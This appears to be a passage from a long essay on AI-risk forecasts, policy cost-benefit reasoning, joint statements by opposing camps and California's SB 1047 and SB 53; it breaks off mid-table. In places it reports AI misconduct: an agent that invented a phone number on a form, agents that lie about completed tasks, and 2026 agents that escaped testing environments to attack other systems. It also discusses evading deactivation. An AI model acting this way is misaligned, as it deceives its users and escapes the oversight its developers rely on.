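Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. The groups nearly agree over a thousand years, partly because the period is longer but in large part because the forecast covers a wider set of outcomes. Before 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for the wider set of outcomes.

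People who nearly agree about the danger over the next thousand years can still disagree about what to do now. A skeptic who expects most of the danger to come after 2100 may think that there is plenty of time to learn more and that a pause this decade would do little to reduce that danger.

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups have different worldviews. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that everyone would die only after a long chain of failures. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments and thought survival would require a long chain of successes. This fits what the participants said, but as one commenter on the forum objected, the study didn't test whether they reason the same way about subjects other than AI. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever they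 usually prefer. If so, the difference in worldview may result from the disagreement about AI rather than cause it.

### How good the forecasts have been

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, unlike those about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

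The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. It solved only five of 15 problems, so the result could be partly luck. But the institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

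These errors are evidence against the skeptics' expectation that AI will take a long time to become dangerous. When the panel's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts also usually predict more progress. The errors are weaker evidence about the risk itself. The skeptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100, but they doubted that it would acquire goals that led it to try to kill everyone, or that it would succeed if it did, and a programming score doesn't test either claim.

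The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's more recent estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

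| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't updates of the 0.12% and 20% from 2023, because the death of one person in ten is a far less extreme outcome than extinction and the institute didn't select this panel for its disagreement. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

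Forecasts of how people will change their minds deserve even less trust than forecasts of events. In 2023, concerned participants spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. Some also expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but lowered them within weeks because policymakers were paying attention.

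### From a forecast to a policy

The 2023 study asked participants how news of certain policies would affect their forecasts, but not which policies they supported. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22% if they didn't. The skeptics' median would be 0.09% with a pause and 0.10% without. A US law requiring testing before deployment wouldn't change either group's median.

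Most participants seem to have considered everything they would infer from news of a pause or a testing law, not just the policy's own effects. The concerned group therefore may not think that a pause would itself cut the risk by more than half, or that a testing law would do nothing. A world whose governments can agree on a pause and enforce it is probably better at handling AI in other ways too. A testing law might reduce the risk, but legislators might also have passed it because something had alarmed them, and the two effects could cancel out.

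One skeptic argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity call for the same policy response, because both are far too high. Whether that is right depends on the price of the response. Suppose a measure costs C and cuts the risk p of a loss L by a fraction r. Its expected benefit is p × r × L, so it is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

If the measure cuts the risk by a tenth, r is 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should then accept a cost of up to 0.00012 L, and someone who puts it at 20% should accept up to 0.02 L, about 170 times as much. Such a measure is worth taking on both forecasts if it costs less than 0.00012 L, and on neither if it costs more than 0.02 L.

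Every price in this example is invented. Both people value the loss at $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of world output, and think each measure would cut the risk by a tenth. The skeptic's limit is then $120 billion and the concerned participant's is $20 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Skeptic at 0.12% | Concerned at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports for frontier models | $10 billion | Accepts | Accepts |
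| A pause in training stronger models | $500 billion | Rejects | Accepts |
| A ban that lasts for decades | $50 trillion | Rejects | Rejects |

The skeptic's remark about 1% and 25% therefore holds for cheap measures. With the same loss and the same r, the 1% estimate justifies spending up to $1 trillion, and the 25% estimate justifies up to $25 trillion. Both estimates justify any measure that costs less than $1 trillion, but only the 25% estimate justifies one that costs $5 trillion.

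The group labels are a poor guide to these limits. The most worried skeptic finished the study at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so their limits are $2 trillion and $2.4 trillion, and they would agree about nearly every policy. The least worried skeptic, at 0.0001%, would pay no more than $100 million, which is 20,000 times less than the most worried skeptic would pay. The concerned participant who finished at 55% would accept even the $50 trillion ban.

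The median expert in the 2026 panel put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With the same r and L, that expert should be willing to pay five times as much for protection in the rapid scenario. Two people with the same values could therefore want quite different laws just because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse an answer.

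A measure may have benefits besides preventing the catastrophe. If tests also make smaller disasters less likely, a skeptic about extinction has another reason to want them. A superforecaster who sees a 70% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion should pay up to $7 billion to cut that chance by a tenth, even if the extinction risk is zero. The 2023 skeptics gave a 7.6% chance to the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, which suggests that they would support more than their 0.12% implies if the measure also works against those outcomes.

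People also disagree about r, which can be negative. Some people expect a prohibition to push AI development into secret projects or toward less careful companies. If they are right, a prohibition would raise the risk, and the higher someone's estimate of p, the more firmly they should oppose it. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree strongly about a pause. People put different values on L too, especially if some of them count all the future generations that extinction would prevent.

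The estimate of p may be too unreliable to depend on this heavily. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research center, recommends that policymakers also assess the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur and of the evidence that it won't. The answers might support a range such as 0.1% to 5% instead of one number. In the example above, this range would give limits from $100 billion to $5 trillion. The $10 billion cost of the tests would be within the limit at either end, but whether the $500 billion cost of the pause was within it would depend on the true value of p.

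### Rules that wait for an event

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can sometimes support the same rule if it takes effect only after a stated event, because the rule then imposes burdens only in circumstances that would worry the skeptics too.

One example, based on the METR question from 2023, is a rule that would stop the training of stronger models if METR or a similar group concluded that today's best models can spread copies of themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. As before, the pause costs $500 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, and the loss is $1,000 trillion. The table shows participants' median forecasts from 2023, made before any discussion of such a rule.

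| Estimate | Median skeptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.1% | 25% |
| Value of a pause now | $100 billion | $25 trillion |
| Chance of the trigger by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if the trigger occurs | 1% | 25% |
| Value of a pause after the trigger | $1 trillion | $25 trillion |

The skeptic would reject an immediate pause, because it costs five times what it is worth. But after the trigger the pause would be worth twice its cost, so the skeptic can vote for the conditional rule today. The skeptic also thinks the rule will probably never take effect, which puts the rule's expected cost at only $5 billion. The concerned participant would accept either version.

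However, a trigger can't build a coalition if it alarms only people who were already alarmed, so it has to change the skeptic's estimate by enough to justify the pause. If the pause cost $2 trillion, the skeptic would still refuse after the trigger, because they would value the pause at only $1 trillion.

The concerned participant gives up more under the conditional rule. If METR never reports the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant would still put the risk at about 23% and still want a pause, but the rule wouldn't provide one. That participant could prefer the conditional rule to no rule and still oppose it as a substitute for pausing now. The rule also works only if the warning comes before the disaster. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected warning events to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but someone who expects little or no warning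 has much less reason to wait for one.

### Disputes over the trigger

People who agree on a conditional rule in principle can still disagree about whether its condition is met. One skeptic in the 2023 study, identified as James, doubted that a yes on the METR question would mean much. He argued that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the question didn't require them to use those abilities outside a test. Some in the concerned group would be more worried by such a finding because it meant that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that the tests had detected the abilities. On another question, about whether AI models had shown that they seek resources and self-preservation, a concerned participant identified as Wesley complained that his forecast depended almost entirely on who was judging.

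A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues raised a similar problem, arguing that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialized hardware, since humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. If a law used those criteria, a company could argue that its model had passed all the alarming parts of the test and failed on a technicality.

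The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That was a reasonable reading of the question, but it would have led to a long legal dispute if billions of dollars had depended on it.

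The choice of judge matters as much as the wording. Another question in the 2023 study was whether experts chosen by the concerned team would find a solution to the alignment problem by 2030. A yes would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged. A trigger is likely to fail in the same way if only one side trusts the people who declare it. A panel that both sides appoint before anyone knows the test results would have a better chance, though its members could still disagree.

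Someone also has to carry out a conditional rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

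Anthropic could have adopted the new condition without coming to think the risk was smaller. A company could oppose pausing alone and still support the same pause for the whole industry, like the commenter on Tegmark's post who wanted global coordination. But if every company adopted the new condition and the race was close, none would have a significant lead, so none would stop, however alarming the test results were.

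A skeptic who had accepted the pledge because the trigger seemed unlikely would lose almost nothing if it were removed, while a safety advocate who had stopped demanding a law in exchange for the pledge would lose everything gained from the bargain. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel who expected governments to act late argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action. That argument is weaker if a company can withdraw its restraint when restraint puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A law could keep the same trigger, apply it to every company at once and give the decision to someone other than the company that would have to stop. A legislature could repeal that law too, but only by a public vote.

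## Writing joint statements with opponents

A law with an agreed trigger still has to be written, and people who disagree can learn more by drafting a text together than by reading each other's survey answers. Each person has to accept every sentence, so they notice vague words and clauses they object to while they can still ask what the other side meant. In November 2025, five people known for opposing views of the next decade published an essay they wrote this way.

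### Two views of the same decade

Both views reached a large audience in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next ten years than the Industrial Revolution had. They expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems could do AI research, because each generation would then help to build a better one. They presented this as a detailed story. Co-author Eli Lifland later said they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, even if particular details were unlikely (AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Its timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

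Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view two weeks later in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish new methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but product development and adoption move only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

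Since Narayanan and Kapoor expect most benefits and harms to come from deployment, they worry less about how fast the methods improve. They think people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic laws designed for superintelligence would make things much worse. Narayanan seems not to have changed his views much since then. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the transformation to take decades.

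### A failed search for disagreement

In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown research center, hosted a workshop whose participants included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They spent two days looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

Carlini brought a larger group together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with them. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, who wrote *AI 2027* with the last three, are not listed as authors.

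The workshop is better evidence of agreement than an effort to find common ground would be, because its participants were looking for disputes. People who set out to find common ground usually find some, if only out of politeness. But the participants looked only at the near future, where the two views have had the least time to diverge.

### Why the agreement ends at strong AGI

*Common Ground* has eleven points. The first five are forecasts and the other six are mostly about policy.

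In the first two points, the five agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. Until then, people will use AI mostly as a tool, and industries will adopt it gradually. If AI takes over one part of the research process, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in this case their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

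The two sides therefore agree about what the world will be like before and after strong AGI, but disagree about when it will arrive. When the essay appeared, the median date for strong AGI was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. In April their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI by itself, because they think such a system would have to learn from real-world experience, which takes time.

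The period in which all five expect the same things would last only about five years by Kokotajlo's median estimate. It could be even shorter, because the *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, according to a footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the period to last for decades.

### How the shared forecasts are doing

The third point is that AI will soon match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The five thought AI might do this by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even on ARC-AGI-3, a then unreleased set of puzzle environments.

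The word "possible" makes this forecast almost impossible to refute, but later results have supported it. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI, so whether AI has saturated the benchmark depends on which score is used.

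The fourth point balances the third. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting distracted by the website and then lying about having made the booking.

For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. In the meantime, the agent spent about $975 checking whether Apple had answered, and lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number to fill in a form. The sound switch in the published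 app doesn't work.

One run can't show how often an agent would succeed, but the researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. In the newsletter version of the paper, they cite work in which several of them found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. Their survey of similar experiments also found that agents remained brittle when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen, as they often must to book a flight on an ordinary website.

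The five also forecast in the fourth point that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science", which looks less likely to hold. In October 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. His Thanksgiving newsletter, *AI #196*, credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

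These are a blogger's accounts of enormous claims, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI has warned of possible errors in results it hasn't put into machine-checkable form. Mathematics may also not count as "science", and work with a human partner may not count as "independent". But if most of the solutions hold up, it will be hard to argue that the five were right about 2029, which would suggest that opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong.

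It is too early to judge the remaining predictions. The five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that most people would still have jobs then, and that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet.

### Six policy points and their reservations

| Policy point | What it specifies | Reservation or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research, and treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Four research areas; no funder or amount | The *AI 2027* authors think alignment is essential for strong AGI; Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on other controls |
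| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems autonomously | Examples such as nuclear weapons, data centers and government decisions; no enforcer | The *AI 2027* authors may want to hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Require transparency and independent audits | Who must disclose, what, and when auditors test; no threshold, start date or penalty | None |
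| Build governments' capacity to follow AI | Purposes such as testing models that affect national security; no agency or budget | None |
| Let AI spread through the economy | Almost nothing | They don't recommend adopting AI everywhere as fast as possible |
| Prevent a secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI | What information companies should release; no response if it happens | The *AI 2027* authors expect rapid self-improvement; Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks |

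The point on transparency comes closest to a specific proposal. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors would test systems during and at the end of training. The five also want developers to explain why they believe their systems are safe, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. But someone drafting a bill would still have to decide which models count as frontier, who chooses the auditors, and what happens if a model fails.

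The alignment point names research areas such as interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. It doesn't specify how much to spend on them, and the two sides may have very different amounts in mind. Two months earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had said that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Someone who believes this could support a modest research program and think it was enough. The *AI 2027* side agrees that other controls can handle weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

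The point on critical systems is headed with the claim that AIs "must not make important decisions", but its text covers only current AIs and autonomous control. The two sides' views on future AIs are the opposite of what a reader might expect. The people more worried about AI might one day give it important responsibilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will remain a job for people. If a legislature considered letting the rule expire, the more worried side could be the one in favor.

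The last point resembles the conditional rules that skeptics and worried forecasters could both accept. All five think that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree to watch for it without expecting it, and they want companies to be open about AI development anyway. But the text doesn't say what should happen if someone discovers such progress. If a government learned that a company was secretly using AI to build much stronger AI, the five might disagree about whether to publish the facts or shut the project down.

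### A joint text without a middle ground

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was surprisingly hard to find. They wrote that each view is a coherent account of how technology changes society, and that mixing parts of both risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, averaging 2030 and 2070 gives a prediction of strong AGI in 2050 that neither account explains, because the first date depends on AI research speeding itself up and the second on the slow pace of real-world learning.

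The same guide announced a forthcoming joint statement, and Narayanan and Kapoor evidently saw no contradiction. A middle ground would be a third theory, whereas the joint essay lists what follows from both existing theories without changing either. They valued this incompletely theorized agreement because they considered common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They also warned that even the easy policies would be a huge challenge in practice.

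The two texts still conflict on AI adoption. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor found it remarkable that they and the *AI 2027* authors disagreed even about observable facts, such as how fast people are adopting AI. In the joint essay, all five expect adoption to be "fairly gradual" until strong AGI. They could all accept that phrase while disagreeing about the present, because it contains no number. A specific forecast, such as "no more than 10% of working hours by 2028", might have revived the dispute.

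The guide also helps explain why joint drafting succeeded where published replies had not. Scott Alexander had written a long response to *AI as Normal Technology*, but Narayanan and Kapoor felt that he mostly talked past them. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that there was no evolutionary reason for the human brain to have reached its limit at forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor used "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, so Alexander had answered a different claim. A co-author who misread the sentence this way would have found out in the next round of edits. Narayanan and Kapoor had also held eight to ten moderated conversations with opponents over the previous year, and found that format much better than exchanging essays.

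### The metrics they promised

The five ended their essay by saying they were still working together on metrics to show which of the two futures is coming. One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and whether AI would still be normal if it did 60% to 70% of AI research tasks while people supplied the new ideas.

The five don't appear to have published joint metrics yet. The closest published work is CRUX, the project behind the iPhone app experiment. Its members come from universities, companies, nonprofits and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they have a range of expectations about AI. They include Kapoor and Narayanan but nobody who wrote *AI 2027*. The team plans to test how far AI can automate AI research, which is directly relevant to the dispute.

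Meanwhile, the other side has been working on its own forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple model of when AI will be able to automate coding. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

uplift after t years = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of years the quantity in brackets takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimate of today's uplift is 2. He treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because METR thinks the developers who expected AI to help them most were less likely to take part. At the high end, an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4.

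The growing quantity is therefore 1 on Kokotajlo's estimate, 0.04 on the lowest and 3 on the highest. It would have to double about 4.6 times to get from 0.04 to 1, and another 1.6 times to get from 1 to 3. If it doubled every six months (an invented figure), the lowest estimate would put automated coding about 2.3 years later than Kokotajlo's, and the highest about ten months earlier. An agreed measurement of its current value could therefore shift the *AI 2027* authors' forecasts by years.

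It would probably change Narayanan and Kapoor's views much less. They don't think faster AI research leads to superintelligence, because they think the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. To settle the dispute, metrics would have to cover both the speed of research and what happens outside the laboratory, such as how many working hours people spend with AI and whether companies let it act without supervision.

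### Other texts by people who disagree

Smaller groups can agree on more specific proposals. In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published four in *TIME*. They wanted frontier companies to disclose major new capabilities when they find them, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, publish their reasoning about risks, and protect whistleblowers. A year later Kokotajlo signed the 2025 superintelligence statement and Ball criticized it. Someone who saw only that dispute over prohibition would not know that the two had already agreed on what companies should disclose.

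Larger groups have tended to agree on research or evidence. The 2025 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from eleven countries. It lists priorities for research on building trustworthy AI, assessing its risks and controlling it after release, but doesn't require companies to do anything.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes another example, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. Its 96 authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. The report's main purpose was to summarize evidence, so its authors didn't have to choose among policies. They did report broad agreement that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much risk the release adds to what already exists. Experts still disagree about the size of that added risk.

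### A proposal for the whole field

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the field needs a standing process for reaching agreement, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should run it. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could involve far more researchers than a workshop can. He proposes a few small trials: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

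His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from a range of regions and disciplines. The authors try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and may set out alternative interpretations. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

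Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus, since some predict that AI will replace all human labor by 2027 and others call it a normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after years of effort, so the difficulty shouldn't stop AI researchers from trying. He adds that people with opposed views can still want the same things, such as better ways to measure AI, and can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty even when they disagree about the answer.

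The last two replies are more convincing than the comparison with climate science, and the joint essay supports them. But Bommasani makes the task easier by choosing technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are valid, or whether the amount of computation used in training is a good way to decide which models a law covers. He deliberately leaves out broader questions, such as whether to regulate AI now. Agreement on a threshold would help legislators write a law, but they still wouldn't know whether researchers want regulation.

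He also acknowledges the criticism that IPCC authors may leave out or play down extreme possibilities because they can most easily agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a conference that published only what everyone accepted could say little about the danger that worries safety advocates most.

### How joint texts mislead

People who volunteer to write with an opponent are unusual in that they have time for it, probably get on with the other side, and expect to find something in common. The five people who wrote the joint essay also share an interest in forecasting and measurement. None of them wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and none is a critic who refuses to work with people who warn about extinction. Their agreement on audits is good evidence of what five influential people think, but much weaker evidence about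 the groups that readers associate with them.

The text can also leave out what its authors disagree about most. Kokotajlo had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence only weeks before the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such drastic measures, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for their preferred approach of spreading defenses across society rather than restricting access to AI. The essay doesn't mention a prohibition, limits on access, a pause, licensing or open weights. A reader can't tell whether the five discussed these measures and gave up, or never raised them. "We agree more than we disagree" would be a poor description of their views on policy if it had to cover the missing measures too.

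Drafters could reduce this problem by publishing the clauses they couldn't agree on, along with who objected and why. The five already did something similar for forecasts when they printed their separate dates for strong AGI. For audits, they could start with a case in which an auditor finds, halfway through training, that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. Some of them might let the auditor stop training, and others might require only a public report. They could print both versions of the clause under the sentence they all signed.

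## Comparing professed views with positions on actual bills

A bill specifies who must do what, from which date and under what penalty, and anyone who backs it shares the blame if it goes badly. In the 2023 survey of experts on AGI laboratories, 98% agreed that the laboratories should assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they didn't have to choose specific rules or take responsibility for the results. When California tried to make such assessments a legal duty a year later, some of the best-known researchers in the field argued against each other in the press.

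Two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener make a good comparison. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53 deals with the same kind of AI model but imposes lighter duties, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Someone who opposed SB 1047 but accepted SB 53 either cared about the differences in the text or had changed their mind for another reason.

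### Who was speaking

Companies and the people who work for them often took different sides. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while employees of OpenAI and its competitors signed a letter supporting it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI; and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. The bill's sponsors counted more than 120 such employees. Publicly contradicting an employer is risky, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believe than answers to an anonymous survey.

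The Nation (2024) complained that none of the major AI companies supported California's SB-1047, although their leaders had warned of extinction and asked for regulation. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, made the same complaint about OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet. A company that asks for "regulation" can oppose every bill without contradicting itself, which is a good reason to give companies little credit for such general calls. Anthropic opposed an early version of the bill, then decided after several amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

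Individual researchers also had ties to interested parties. Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, runs an AI investment fund. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who became its most prominent academic critic, had a start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Business lobbyists publicized Li's op-ed in CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* the day after it appeared. Yann LeCun, who also opposed the bill, worked for Meta, which fought it. Wiener's office helped arrange an op-ed by Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill.

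This makes it worth comparing their statements about the bill with its text, though it doesn't show that anyone was insincere.

### The two bills, clause by clause

The table compares the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom with the text of the later law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The number 10^26 refers to the computing operations used to train a model.

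| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, or of expensive modifications of them | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Written before training, followed, and published with redactions; must show reasonable care to avoid "critical harm" | Written, followed and published; must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk |
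| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed if the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Liability | State attorney general could sue for damages, and for penalties of up to 10% of the training run's computing cost (30% for repeat violations) | State attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
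| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; no injury necessary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; three of the four categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents |

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

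The two bills differ most in the row on release. SB 1047 would have made release depend on the model itself, whatever its developer's plan said. SB 53 mainly requires companies to write their own rules, publish them and follow them. If a company changes its rules, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it told the public why.

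If the computing for a training run cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer just for failing to file a report.

The incident clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53 would probably apply differently to attacks in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. SB 1047 defined an incident to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That probably covers the attacks, though a company might argue that breaking into a website doesn't raise the risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53, loss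 of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attacks aren't known to have hurt anyone, so a company would have to report them only if the model had deceived its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

### Why researchers supported SB 1047

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum". The four professors stressed that companies wouldn't need a license or anyone's permission to train a model, would assess their own risks, and wouldn't be strictly liable for a catastrophe. They thought that AI might help people build weapons or attack infrastructure within years rather than decades, and that companies under commercial pressure couldn't be trusted to keep voluntary promises. They also strongly endorsed the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

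Some investors had dismissed such dangers as science fiction. The attacks of 2026 count against that view, at least for the danger of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. The attacks weren't catastrophes, however, and it's far from certain that SB 1047 would have prevented them.

### Sorting the objections

The main objections to SB 1047 differed in kind, and some concerned provisions that weren't in the text. Li set out hers in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), and Ng published his in TIME.

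| Objection | Who made it | What the final text says | Kind of dispute |
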